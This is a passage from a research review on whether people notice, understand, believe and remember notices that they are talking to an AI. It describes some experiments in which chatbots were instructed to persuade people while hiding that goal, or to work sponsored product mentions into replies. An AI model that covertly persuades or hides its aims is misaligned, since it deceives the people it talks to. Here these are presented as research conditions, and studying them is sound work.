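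Almost everyone who saw only the AI notice recalled it (97.8%), but 29.5% of the control group recalled one they had not seen. They may have reasoned that a chatbot would normally carry such a notice. Only 1.4% of the people who saw the AI notice alone wrongly recalled a disclosure of the chatbot's intent, which is a less familiar message.

#### The effect on persuasion

The AI notice also made almost no difference to how far the chatbot changed people's opinions. A study with too few participants can miss a real effect, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a limit set in advance, in this case 3.7 points on the 100-point scale of support for a policy. After adjusting for people's initial opinions, they estimated the notice's effect at 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08. The whole interval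 is within the limit, so the study passed the test. An effect of up to two points, about a sixth of the chatbot's total influence, remains possible.

Similar tests showed that the notice had at most small effects on how warmly people felt towards the chatbot and how manipulative they found it. But the notice had hardly any mistaken beliefs to correct, so these results don't show whether correcting one would make a chatbot less persuasive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite another experiment in which a chatbot was similarly persuasive whether people believed it was an AI or a human.

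For the third group, the card added the intent disclosure, a box that read "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The card named the policy the chatbot would argue for, quoted the chatbot's instructions, and disclosed that it had been told to keep its goal secret. Compared with the AI notice alone, the disclosure reduced the chatbot's influence by 6.8 points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). The estimated effect was a reduction for all 60 policies.

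One likely reason is that people knew less about the chatbot's purpose than about its identity. Those who saw the intent disclosure scored 0.71 points higher than those who saw only the AI notice on a seven-point scale of how aware they were of an attempt to persuade them. About 15% of them also argued back in the chat, writing something like "I disagree" or "I'm not convinced", twice the share in the other groups. Only 79% recalled the intent disclosure, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that it reduced persuasion by 8.6 points among people who remembered it because they had seen it.

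People who saw the intent disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, whereas the AI notice alone had no such effect. The disclosure card described the chatbot's aim, methods and secrecy together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The admission that the chatbot had orders to hide its goal may have caused much of the reaction, in which case a more honest campaign would provoke less of a reaction by disclosing its aim.

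The participants also differed from the people a real campaign might contact. They had agreed to a paid study and had to complete two rounds of chat to continue, while a voter at home could close the window as soon as the notice appeared. Software flagged 92 of the participants (6%) as having used AI to write some or all of their text. Excluding them barely changed the results, but people who use AI to answer surveys may be unusually good at recognising it.

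### When people doubt what researchers tell them

Some experiments tell participants they are dealing with a bot or a human and later check whether they believed it. These checks provide some of the evidence on whether people believe a notice.

Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, ran two experiments with 4,171 American adults. Participants played ten rounds of a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or to gain at the other's expense. The researchers told half the participants that their partner was a bot and the other half that it was a person, but the partner was always a computer program. At the end, everyone rated from 1 to 7 how much they thought this partner was "a real person".

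People told they were talking to a bot gave ratings 2.38 points lower than people told they were talking to a human in the first experiment, and 2.03 points lower in the second. If everyone had fully believed what they were told and used the ends of the scale, the gap would have been 6 points. So many people must have been unsure or unconvinced, but a difference between averages can't show how many. It also can't show whether they doubted the "bot" label, which was true, or the "human" label, which was false.

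In the first experiment, people told that their partner was human found a program that copied their previous move more real than one that chose at random. The program's behaviour made no such difference to people told that their partner was a bot. The first group may have kept checking what they were told against their partner's behaviour, while the second group accepted it. This pattern did not appear in the second experiment, so the evidence is weak.

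Telling people they are dealing with a bot can also make them doubt that their next partner is human. In the first experiment, participants who had just played an announced bot rated their next partner, a real person, 0.29 points lower for realness than participants who thought they had played a human. The term m in the fuller formula is meant to capture this kind of side effect. The effect disappeared in the second experiment, where the researchers no longer paired people who had been through the same first round.

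In *A truly human interface* (2015), Corti and Gillespie told 41 people that they would talk for ten minutes with another research participant, then had a chatbot supply every reply. When the replies appeared on a screen, 14 of 21 people (67%) told the interviewer afterwards that they felt they had talked to a computer or robot. When a woman sat opposite and repeated the chatbot's words from an earpiece, 3 of 20 (15%) did. Most of the others thought she was acting or following a script.

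In another experiment, Corti and Gillespie told people that their partner was either passing on a chatbot's words or only pretending to be a chatbot. The partner, a woman, was always passing on a chatbot's words. Eleven of the 30 people who read the replies on a screen wrongly decided she was pretending, as did 22 of the 28 who met her face to face. Both experiments used chatbots that predate large language models, and far fewer people would probably spot a current model. A human face may well still have the same effect, though. If a receptionist read out answers that an AI had written, patients might find it hard to believe a notice that the words were not hers.

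None of these experiments measures b, the share of mistaken people who believe a notice once they understand it. Harrell and Traeger report ratings instead of shares, Corti and Gillespie gave people a false account or a choice of two, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told the truth to people who already knew it. A researcher could measure b by repeating the HeartBot study, showing a clear notice to a randomly chosen half of the women, and asking those who understood it whether they believed it. The other half would see no notice, and their answers would show how many women would have been wrong without one.

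### The same notice with 34% and 2% headroom

Suppose that a company uses one notice in two services. One resembles HeartBot, with headroom of 34%, and the other resembles the campaign chatbot, with headroom of 2%. In both, the notice reaches 95% of the people who would otherwise be wrong. Of those it reaches, 70% notice it. Then 90% of those understand it, 85% of those believe it, and 90% of those remember it when it matters. These rates are invented, but they are the same for both services:

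**0.95 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.90 ≈ 0.458**

The notice therefore corrects about 46% of mistaken people in each service. The table applies this rate to 10,000 users, assuming the notice misleads nobody.

| | Service like HeartBot | Service like the campaign chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without a notice | 3,400 | 200 |
| Corrected by the notice | 1,557 | 92 |
| Still wrong | 1,843 | 108 |
| Rise in correct beliefs | 15.6 percentage points | 0.9 percentage points |
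| People needed per group to detect the rise | About 120 | About 2,800 |

The same notice corrects 17 times as many people in the first service. Correcting everyone who was wrong in the second service would reach 200 people, and a notice in the first would reach as many by working on only 6% of those who were wrong. Given the survey's margin of error for HeartBot's headroom, the rise in the first service could be anywhere from 11 to 20 points, still far above the 0.9 points in the second.

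If the notice also confused 1% of the people who were already right, it would mislead 66 users of the first service and 98 of the second, slightly more than the 92 it corrects there.

The last row of the table assumes an ordinary experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had about 500 people in each group, which is plenty for the first service but far too few for the second.

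## Whether people notice the notice

The 70% noticing rate in that example was an assumption. In experiments with chatbots, the measured rate for an AI notice has ranged from about 20%, for one word in a greeting, to about 97%, for a card that paused the conversation for ten seconds. The rate depends largely on where the notice is, how much it stands out, when it appears and what else the person is trying to do.

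### One word in a greeting

The closest test of an ordinary chatbot notice comes from van der Goot, Koubayová and van Reijmersdal (2024), in *Understanding users' responses to disclosed vs. undisclosed customer service chatbots*. They paid 194 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small online jobs, to complain to a delivery company's chatbot about a pizza that was cold and the wrong one. The chatbot introduced itself as "Sara, a chatbot from Yummy to Eat" to about half of them and as "Sara from Yummy to Eat" to the others.

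Afterwards, participants tried to pick the greeting they had seen from a list. Of those whose greeting included the word "chatbot", 24% picked the right one, 55% chose the greeting without the word, and 19% said they did not remember. In the other group, 5% wrongly chose the version with "chatbot", so the same correction for guessing as before gives a noticing rate of about 20%.

The participants were careful workers. The researchers admitted only people who had completed at least 10,000 tasks and had 98% of their work approved, and nobody failed the attention check. But the word was easy to skip because it came in the middle of a polite stock phrase, and the same message then asked for a participant number, the part that needed an answer.

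The 20% figure probably understates how many people noticed, because the question came after several sets of ratings and required them to recognise an exact sentence. Some may have taken in that Sara was a chatbot and then forgotten how they knew. The share who thought Sara was human was 26.6% without the word and 14% with it, a drop of nearly thirteen points. If only a fifth of the people who would have been wrong had noticed the word, it could have lowered that share by only about five points. The larger drop hints that more people noticed, but the difference in beliefs was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

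Van der Goot and colleagues also interviewed eight other people, who chatted with the unlabelled Sara, answered questions about who or what she was, and then had the same conversation with the labelled Sara. Some of them still missed the label, even after those questions.

### A label in the corner of a reply

A separate label beside the text can also go unseen. The best evidence comes from a similar notice that disclosed advertising rather than AI. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), 179 American adults used a chatbot for everyday tasks such as planning meals or writing a story. The researchers told them the study was about the chatbot's personality. For two thirds of them, the chatbot worked product recommendations into its answers. For 58 of these people, every reply with a recommendation also had a small blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right.

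When the researchers asked directly about the link, roughly half of the 58 people said they had not noticed it. Most probably had several chances to, since conversations with advertising mentioned the products about eight times on average. Only three or four people clicked the link (the paper gives both numbers), while many more asked the chatbot about the advertisements or told it to stop.

Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses*, a popular account of their experiment, say that half of these participants did not notice the advertising language in the replies. But the question in the original paper was about the icon, and between 67% and 88% of people in the groups with advertising did notice products or brands. The finding that half did not notice is therefore better evidence about small labels than about whether people can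 spot an advertisement. It also relies on self-reports, and a question that mentions an icon may lead some people to say they saw it.

The label's position probably made people less likely to notice it. With the larger of the two AI models in the study, a typical reply ran to nearly 400 words, and the link came at the end. Anyone who found what they needed earlier had no reason to read that far.

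The small grey line under many chat windows has the same weakness, and its wording often gives people little reason to look. It usually warns that AI can make mistakes. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), respondents rated such warnings poorly, and most already knew that AI makes errors. The study measured what people thought of the wording, not whether they saw it. Still, a company that adds "You are talking to an AI" to this line puts the notice where regular users don't expect to learn anything.

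### A notice that stops people

About 97% of people noticed Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's ten-second card, which differed from the grey line in almost every respect. The card had a page to itself, and participants could not continue until the ten seconds were up. The experiment cannot show whether the delay, the separate page or the banners that followed contributed most to that rate.

The delay drove few people away. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, 1,025 participants reached a card, with or without the intent disclosure. Five dropped out while it was on the screen, and another ten before the chat started. But the participants expected to be paid. A customer trying to cancel a flight may resent a ten-second wait, and a company may not want to impose one.

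A company could instead make people press a button to confirm that they have read the notice. This guarantees that the notice appeared and that the person responded to it, but people can press a button without reading. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) tested pop-up warnings about how AI changes people's writing, in an experiment with 669 writers. Those who got a warning had to acknowledge it before editing an AI-written paragraph and again before choosing which version they preferred. No version of the warning reliably changed how often they edited the text or preferred the AI's version to their own. They may have read the warning and not cared, or dismissed it unread, and their clicks would be the same in both cases.

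People can ignore a banner that stays in view, because it requires no response. Ibrahim and colleagues report no measure of whether people saw their "not human" banner, so its lack of any detectable effect could mean that people ignored it, or that they read it but already knew they were talking to an AI. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a study of AI disclaimers with 52 respondents, also lacks such a measure and recommends that future studies use eye tracking or reading times.

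### What eye tracking shows

An eye tracker is a camera that records where on a screen a person looks and for how long. It doesn't rely on people remembering whether they saw a notice, but researchers have used it more on advertising labels than on chatbot notices, so most of this evidence is indirect.

A label's position strongly affects whether people look at it. Wojdynski and Evans tracked people's eyes as they read paid advertisements presented as online articles. According to the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*, 40% of readers looked at the label when it was at the top of the page, 60% when it was at the bottom and 90% when it was in the middle. Readers seem to skip the top of a page on their way to the story, but a label in the middle interrupts them.

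A chat has no fixed middle because the messages keep moving. The nearest equivalent would be a notice that appears in the conversation as a separate message. The word "chatbot" also appeared in the conversation with Sara, but it was in the same sentence as her name, in a message that also contained a request.

Looking at a label was not enough to make most people in these studies recognise an article as advertising. Only 17% of the people in the eye-tracking experiment did so. In an earlier experiment without eye tracking, 17 of 242 people (7%) did, and they were seven times more likely to do so when the label read "advertising" or "sponsored content" than when it used a vaguer phrase such as "brand voice". Boston University's *Content Confusion in an Era of Fake News* reports that people recognised paid articles more often when the label combined explicit words with a prominent format, such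 as large, heavy type in a red box.

Jost, Kruschinski and colleagues (2022), in *Invisible transparency*, measured both looking and remembering in 177 German students. The students browsed a made-up Facebook feed of seven posts, including one political party advertisement, and then reported how many of the posts had been sponsored.

| Notice on the advertisement | People | Looked at the notice | Knew that one post was sponsored | Knew, among those who looked |
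|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored", under the party's name | 103 | 36% | 10% | 5% |
| "Sponsored – paid for by" the party, in the same place | 39 | 41% | 18% | 19% |
| The longer wording, in a blue frame around the post | 35 | 43% | 49% | 73% |

The blue frame attracted hardly any more looks than Facebook's own labels, but people who looked at it were far more likely to know afterwards that they had seen an advertisement. Jost and colleagues counted any pause of at least 80 milliseconds as a look, which is long enough for the eye to land on a word but not necessarily to take it in. A company that reported only how many customers looked at its AI notice would therefore overstate how many took it in.

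The figures also imply that about 6 of the 20 people who never looked straight at the framed notice still gave the right answer. They may have seen the blue border in their peripheral vision, guessed, or recognised the advertisement from its content. With groups this small, a few people more or fewer would change the percentages a good deal. Jost and colleagues also tested the oldest label several months before the other two, so the comparison between the two longer notices is more reliable than comparisons with the oldest label.

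An eye tracker cannot distinguish a reader who is absorbing a notice from one who is puzzled by it. In *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026), an experiment on news articles written with AI's help, one-line notices led to longer pauses and more eye movements, while detailed notices did not, even though they contained more to read. Interviews suggested that this was because the short notices left readers wondering what the AI had done.

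*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* found that labelling pictures of faces did not affect how soon people looked at the face, but did affect how they explored it afterwards. This change in gaze suggests that people took in the label, without anyone having to ask them.

### Spoken opening lines

Position and type size do not apply on the phone. A caller cannot skim past a spoken notice, which is an advantage over text, but she cannot go back to it either. She may be turning down the radio or looking for her prescription when it plays, or she may talk over it. If Emma stops speaking whenever a caller interrupts, as it should, a patient who says "Hello, I need an appointment" straight away could cut off the notice before the word "AI".

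In April 2025, an AI interviewer phoned 104 members of an American survey panel. Nobody had told them to expect an AI, but the interviewer explicitly identified itself as one in its introduction and let them end the call. *AI Telephone Surveying* (Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 70 people picked up at least once and 29 of them hung up during the introduction.

Those 29 people may not all have heard the notice and objected to it. Some may have hung up before the AI was mentioned, and people hang up on human interviewers too. Leybzon and colleagues had no human make the same calls for comparison, and did not check who had heard the notice. Technical problems may also have played a part. When the system called the same panel six weeks earlier, 58% of those who answered left during the introduction. That fell to 41% after the company fixed the system's stuttering and long silences,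 although the second round also took place on different days of the week. Some of the people who stayed on in April may have recognised the interviewer from March, and would have known it was an AI without listening to the notice.

Sales data are better evidence. Van der Goot and colleagues cite a field experiment by Luo and colleagues (2019) in which voice bots that disclosed their identity at the start of the conversation made 79.7% fewer sales than bots that did not. If the disclosure was the only difference between the calls, at least roughly 80% of the customers who would otherwise have bought something must have heard it and understood enough to react. Others may have heard it and not minded.

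The estimate covers only likely buyers, who were presumably listening to the bot's offer. A patient in pain who wants to get past the greeting may listen less closely. Still, the estimate shows that a spoken opening line can reach most of a company's likely buyers outside a laboratory, without anyone paying them to listen.

### Whether paid participants notice more than customers

People in experiments have reasons to pay attention that customers lack, because they expect questions afterwards and can lose their payment for careless answers. Researchers also remove the least attentive participants. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's 97% covers only people who passed this screening. Before showing anyone a card, the researchers turned away 56 people who gave incoherent answers to an open question and 53 who failed both attention checks.

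Yet paid participants often miss notices as well, as they did with Sara's greeting and the "Sponsored" link. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) reports that some participants said they had seen no warning label on headlines that had one, while others remembered labels that were never there. In *Blending in or standing out?* (2025), an eye-tracking study of 152 people scrolling through an imitation Instagram feed, some did not notice the advertising labels until late in the session.

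Customers may not always pay less attention, however. A participant with a fictional complaint about a pizza has no stake in who Sara is, but a person disputing a real bill might care a lot and read the greeting with more suspicion than any participant would. The objection is strongest for notices like the card, which work by giving people time to read, because a participant has to wait out the ten seconds while a customer can look at another tab.

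Asking people whether they saw a notice can also inflate the number who say they did. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) avoided this by having people review computer code, some of it with a label disclosing AI use, without ever asking about the label. The researchers searched the reviewers' optional comments for words such as "AI" or "ChatGPT", and found them in 28 of 238 comments on labelled code (12%) and 7 of 236 on unlabelled code (3%). So at least some reviewers noticed the label. The share who did was probably much higher than the nine-point difference, because reviewers could see the label without mentioning it.

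Field measurements could show how often people notice disclosures in ordinary use, but few exist. The sales experiment gives a minimum rate for spoken disclosures. There seems to be no comparable figure for written chatbot notices, so it is unclear how far the laboratory rates for text are from those on a real website.

### Who is most likely to miss a notice

Older people, children, people who use screen readers and people reading in a second language have plausible reasons to miss a notice. The studies mostly recruited other people, so there is little data on any of these groups. Most of the students in Jost and colleagues' experiment never looked at the notice, even though they were 22 years old on average and nearly all active Facebook users.

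About 14% of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants were 65 or over, which would be around 68 of the 494 people who saw only the AI notice. Of those 494, 11 failed to recall it. Even if all 11 were 65 or over, about 84% of that age group would have recalled the notice. Age is therefore no great obstacle to noticing a large card, at least among older people who take surveys online. It may matter much more when the notice is in small grey type, or is a quick sentence spoken on the phone to someone with hearing loss.

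Research on **children and teenagers** is just beginning. *See, trust, and interact* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) used eye tracking with 60 pupils at a high school in Henan, China, who saw AI-generated news and comments with no disclosure, a simple one or a detailed one. With about 20 pupils per group, the experiment could detect only large differences. It included no adults, so it cannot show whether teenagers miss disclosures more often than adults do. Colorado's plan to give minors the more prominent notice is a sensible precaution, but it isn't based on a measured difference between minors and adults.

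All eight of van der Goot and colleagues' interviewees were non-native English speakers, and some missed the English notice. But most were highly educated, and there were no native speakers to compare them with. In the experiment, only about 26 of the 194 participants had a first language other than English, too few to say whether they did worse.

Screen readers are programs that read a page aloud or send it to a braille display, one item at a time. A sighted person may notice a banner while typing, but a screen reader user who jumps straight to the text box may never reach a banner above the chat, however large its type. Screen readers also can't read a badge that is only an image with no text description. A notice in the first message would reach these users in the same way as the rest of the conversation.

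## What people understand a notice to mean

Patients who hear "This is an AI-powered assistant" when Emma answers the phone may understand that a machine is speaking but not know that a member of staff will read what they say. They may also be wrong about whether an AI feels anything, remembers their last call, keeps what they say private or can make a promise that binds the surgery.

A notice can therefore succeed or fail at conveying the source of the words, human involvement (whether a person reads, edits or can take over), and the nature of the AI. An identity belief covers only the first two, so someone can know that they are talking to an AI and how people are involved, but still be wrong about what the AI is like.

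Survey data suggest that many people know what chatbots do but not how they work. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults, and *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reanalyzes their data. When asked what chatbots do, 86% correctly answered that they write and answer questions with text. Only 28% knew that a chatbot responds by guessing which words should come next. Another 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each answer. At least 58% of the sample must therefore have known what chatbots do but not how they do it. Regular users did no better, with 27% correctly answering how chatbots respond.

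The database answer is less wrong than it used to be, since many chatbots now search the web before they reply. The 6% matter more for disclosure, because they could read "You are talking to an AI chatbot", agree with it, and still believe that a person is typing. If a survey's only question was whether they had used an AI, their answers would count as correct.

There seem to be no figures on how many people think a chatbot keeps secrets or can be held to its promises. The correct belief also depends on the product. Some chatbots store personal details for months and others keep nothing once the window closes, and a user cannot tell from the word "AI" which kind they are using.

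### Whether a person is involved

Some companies put a chatbot and human staff behind a single chat window. Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2023), in *More Than a Bot?*, studied one such service at a multinational telecommunications company. The service introduced itself as "Lisa, an automated chatbot". The software replied automatically when its confidence that it had recognised the customer's request was above 95%. Otherwise, an employee approved the suggested reply, edited it or wrote a new one.

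Employees stepped in during 60.8% of the chats in the study and sent about one in seven of the messages customers received. Lisa's introduction was accurate about the software but did not indicate to customers that employees also sent messages.

For two weeks in February 2019, the researchers randomly varied what 8,966 customers read. Some saw an extra sentence at the start saying that if Lisa did not know the answer, "my human colleague will read your message and give you an answer". Some saw a message at the handover saying that Lisa was passing the question to a human colleague. Others saw both or neither.

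To check what these messages conveyed, Gnewuch and colleagues showed 120 other people a video of a similar chat and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that a human had been involved.

| What the chatbot disclosed about staff | Average agreement that a human was involved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.46 |
| At the start, that a colleague might answer | 3.76 |
| At the handover, that a colleague would answer | 6.17 |
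| Both | 6.06 |

Without either message, viewers were nearly certain that no human had taken part. The opening sentence alone left them divided, which is reasonable because it told them only that a colleague might step in. The message at the handover settled the question for most viewers. However, these viewers were paid to watch a video, and real customers may read less carefully.

People may reveal more if they wrongly believe that no human will read what they write. *Consumers prefer dealing with chatbots over humans when buying 'embarrassing' products online* (Roddel, 2025) describes research in which shoppers preferred a chatbot for products such as diarrhoea medicine and acne cream, even when they were alone at home. If they prefer chatbots because no person will know, a notice that mentions only a chatbot could lead them to write something they would never have told the employee who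 reads it. Similarly, a patient might tell Emma about a symptom she would have kept from the receptionist, who then sees it in the written request.

In an Ipsos (2024) survey about online shopping, 14% of 594 people said they could not tell whether a chatbot was AI or human, or when one handed over to the other. Half said they could tell an AI by how it engaged with them, and 36% said the company made it clear. The survey did not test whether that half were right, and the Turing tests give reason to doubt that they were.

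### What different wordings suggest

The words in a notice can affect all of these beliefs. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) gave each of 397 people one of ten terms for a system that makes or supports decisions, with about 40 people per term. Participants then rated statements about the system, such as that it "has intentions".

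People found "artificial intelligence" more humanlike than "automated system", "computer program" or "computer". They also thought it more complex and more capable than an automated system. The choice of term accounted for 14% of the variation in how humanlike the system seemed and 44% in how familiar. So a company that replaces "automated" with "AI" may make the technology clearer but also encourage people to imagine something more like a mind.

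The term made no significant difference when participants compared the system with a human at thirteen tasks, such as diagnosing illness or predicting the weather. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison may have led participants to read every term as "not a human". If so, many of these terms would identify the source about equally well and differ mainly in what they imply about the system. But the study was done before ChatGPT, when "AI" may have made people think of films more often than chatbots, and it concerned decisions rather than conversations.

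No published experiment seems to have compared the common wordings of chat notices on all three points. The table gives the most likely readings, based on the words and the studies above.

| Wording | Source | Human involvement | Nature of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Virtual assistant" | Unclear: could be a person working remotely | Unclear | A helper of some kind |
| "Automated system" | A machine | Probably none | Simple, perhaps like a phone menu |
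| "Chatbot" or "bot" | A machine, for those who know the word | Probably none | A program that chats |
| "AI" | A machine | Unclear | Capable, complex, somewhat humanlike |
| "Sara" with an AI badge | A machine, or a woman who uses AI | Unclear | Has a name and perhaps a personality |
| "AI-assisted by our team" | People, with a machine's help | Staff write or check every reply | A tool |

"AI-assisted by our team" is accurate if an employee approves each message. If the AI writes everything and the team only maintains the software, the phrase misleads people about who writes the messages and what the staff do. "Automated" can mislead in the opposite direction, as it did with Lisa.

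A human first name can also suggest a human, even when a disclosure appears next to it. In the pizza experiment, some people introduced to "Sara, a chatbot" still thought she was human, though many had probably missed the word "chatbot". Van der Goot and colleagues also describe earlier interviews about nine real customer service chatbots. The chatbots' names, pictures and gender led some people to think they had talked with a person, while others recognised the chatbot and found the name and picture deceptive.

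Emma's manufacturer could avoid most of these problems with two sentences: "I'm an AI system. A member of staff will read what you tell me." The second sentence takes about three seconds to say and corrects a mistake that replacing "AI" with a synonym would not. Patients would still not know from this notice whether Emma remembers them.

### Social responses to known machines

People often treat machines socially even when they know they are dealing with machines. Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues showed this in experiments with ordinary computers in the 1990s. Their theory, Computers Are Social Actors, holds that people apply the social rules they use with other people to technology without thinking about it.

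Researchers took a known finding about how people treat each other and replaced one of the people with a computer. For example, people tend to favour members of their own team. When researchers put someone on the blue team with a "blue" computer, that person thought better of it and cooperated with it more than someone paired with a computer of another colour. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a review of this and related research, lists similar results for manners. People preferred computers that flattered them, and liked a computer better when it praised other computers than when it praised itself.

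Participants also returned a computer's politeness and applied gender stereotypes to it, although they knew without a notice that it was a computer. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), they did so even when they explicitly denied that computers deserved social treatment.

The tendency to treat computers as if they were human may not last. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated one of the original experiments and found that participants did not treat a desktop computer this way. She suggests that people may do so only with new technology. Alternatively, the original result may have been partly luck, which a single replication cannot rule out.

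Researchers disagree about what this means for chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the theory should still apply to them, because they are new and give much stronger social cues than a desktop computer. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a revised version of the theory, in which people gradually learn separate habits for dealing with machines. On that view, someone who thanks a chatbot may be following a habit learned for chatbots rather than mistaking it for a person.

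People can respond socially even to a chatbot that offers little in return. In *Personally speaking* (Ferland, Qu and Koutstaal, 2026), people planned their days by talking to a prototype assistant, which was played by a hidden person. The assistant handled tasks and shared nothing about itself, but users fairly often told it personal things and kept doing so over several sessions. They may have felt they had company, or they may have spoken freely because they thought no human was listening. In the second case, they had understood the source but were wrong about human involvement.

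### Three weeks with Replika

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) is the best test of longer use. The researchers randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof, and 155 finished, 78 of them in the Replika group. The instructions called Replika a chatbot, so participants had been told what it was from the start.

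On days 7, 14 and 21, participants rated how humanlike Replika or the word games seemed. The 22 questions covered whether it could feel pain, love or anger, whether it was conscious of itself and of the participant, and whether it could plan, remember and act morally. The more people had wanted company or support on day 1, the more humanlike they later rated Replika (a correlation of 0.40, where 1 would be a perfect match). Loneliness on day 1 was not linked to ratings of Replika, and wanting company did not predict how humanlike people found the word games.

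Some participants attributed mental states to the word games, perhaps because a puzzle can feel like an opponent. Hardly anyone can have believed that a person was behind Wordle, so high ratings on questions about mental states are weak evidence that someone has misunderstood the source.

These answers don't always show a mistake about the nature of the AI either. A chatbot that stores earlier conversations does remember in a practical sense, and whether an AI could be conscious is disputed. A participant who agreed that Replika could feel hunger had much less reason to do so. The scale averages all these answers, so its scores don't separate the reasonable ones from the errors.

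Chatting with Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. The Replika group wanted company somewhat more than the word-game group did on day 7 (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and day 14, but not on day 21. Replika users who found the chatbot more humanlike reported larger effects on their social lives, mostly for the better.

Guingrich and Graziano used a mediation model to estimate how much of the link between wanting company and reporting a social effect ran through seeing Replika as humanlike. They multiplied the strength of the two steps:

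**0.54 × 0.30 ≈ 0.16, out of a total of 0.29**

Seeing the chatbot as humanlike accounted for a little over half of the link. But the study randomized only who got Replika, not who found it humanlike. People who enjoyed the chats may have rated both the chatbot and its effects more generously, which would produce the same pattern.

### Did the notice fail?

Suppose a user reads "You are talking to an AI" and then apologises to the chatbot for replying late. On one interpretation, the notice failed, because the user can repeat its words on a questionnaire but acts as if someone had been waiting, and a belief that doesn't affect what a person does is hardly a belief. On another, the user understood the notice and apologised anyway, much as people swear at a jammed printer without thinking it can hear. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* calls treating AI like a person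 a "coping strategy", in which people facing a system they can't see into rely on what they know about other people.

For most adults, the evidence favours the second interpretation. People knew that desktop computers were machines in both the 1990s and 2023. If both experiments are sound, people stopped responding socially to these computers while their belief about what the computers were stayed the same, so the social response cannot be a good measure of that belief.

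The experiment with Sara supports the same conclusion. Although 74% of participants across both groups said they had talked to a computer, an AI or a chatbot, the average rating for how humanlike, natural and lifelike she seemed was 5.31 out of 7. Even if everyone else had given her a 7, those who said they had talked to a machine must have averaged at least 4.7, which is on the humanlike side of the midpoint. Van der Goot and colleagues' interviewees kept calling her "she" after they had seen the label. One said, "She still helped me, even though it's a machine".

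Gnewuch and colleagues found that customers who learned that staff might read their messages wrote to Lisa more as they would to a person, with longer and more complex sentences. This suggests that customers who knew only about "an automated chatbot" had not been treating it as a person, since otherwise the news should have made little difference. In a second experiment, conducted online, the researchers traced the change to concern about making a good impression.

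Some social responses do seem to depend on what people believe they are talking to. *When Nobody Around Is Real* (2026) cites a study in which people felt less supported when they knew the source was an AI. A user who feels just as supported after a notice may therefore have missed it or not believed it. The same may be true of the minority who give the wrong answer when asked directly, as some did about Sara despite the label.

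An experiment could test whether the apologies come from a mistaken belief or from habit. It would randomly assign people to see either an ordinary notice or a much more explicit one, then ask both groups a practical question during the chat, such as whether a ten-minute break would keep anyone waiting. If the apologies come from a mistaken belief, the explicit notice should produce more correct answers and fewer apologies. If they come from habit, nearly everyone who apologises should answer correctly even with the ordinary notice, and the explicit notice should change little. The question has to come during the chat because people may know what they are talking to when they stop to think, but forget while absorbed in a conversation.

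### Children and people with cognitive impairment

The Replika participants were between 18 and 72 years old, and the surveys on how chatbots work and what the ten terms suggest also covered only adults. There seems to be no comparable experiment with children, or with people who have dementia or a learning disability, that separates source, human involvement and the nature of the AI. The European Commission expects companies to allow for such users, but companies have little evidence about what that requires.

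Guingrich and Graziano compared the 31 Replika users they classed as more vulnerable with the other 47, and found no significant difference in how much the chatbot had affected their social lives. They based vulnerability on loneliness, low self-esteem, neuroticism, poor social health and mental health conditions, so the comparison didn't test whether cognitive impairment makes a difference.

The case for the second interpretation may be weaker for children and people with dementia. An adult who thanks a chatbot can usually explain that it is software. A six-year-old who says "it's an AI" may have learned the word without knowing whether an AI gets lonely, so a researcher would need to ask about that separately. New York's new law for minors partly addresses this problem by banning output that deceives children about an AI companion's lack of sentience. Someone with dementia may answer correctly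 at the start of a conversation but no longer know the answer ten minutes later, so asking only once would overstate the notice's effect.

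## Whether people remember, and what reminders do

A caller who understood on Monday that Emma is an AI can lose track of it by Friday in several ways. She may forget that a recording told her, which does little harm if she still knows that Emma is a machine. She may remember hearing that the surgery does no blood tests on Fridays, but not whether Emma or a nurse said so. Or she may still know what Emma is but stop thinking about it while she describes her symptoms. This last lapse is the hardest to detect because, if asked what she is talking to, she will think for a moment and answer correctly.

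Researchers have mostly asked people about a notice within minutes of showing it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked straight after the chat, so their high recall rate reflects attention more than memory. The women in the HeartBot survey were asked after four to six weeks, but they had never seen a notice. There is therefore no good estimate of r, the last term in the formula. Measuring it will require a control group, because some people recall notices they never saw.

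### Forgetting which statements came from an AI

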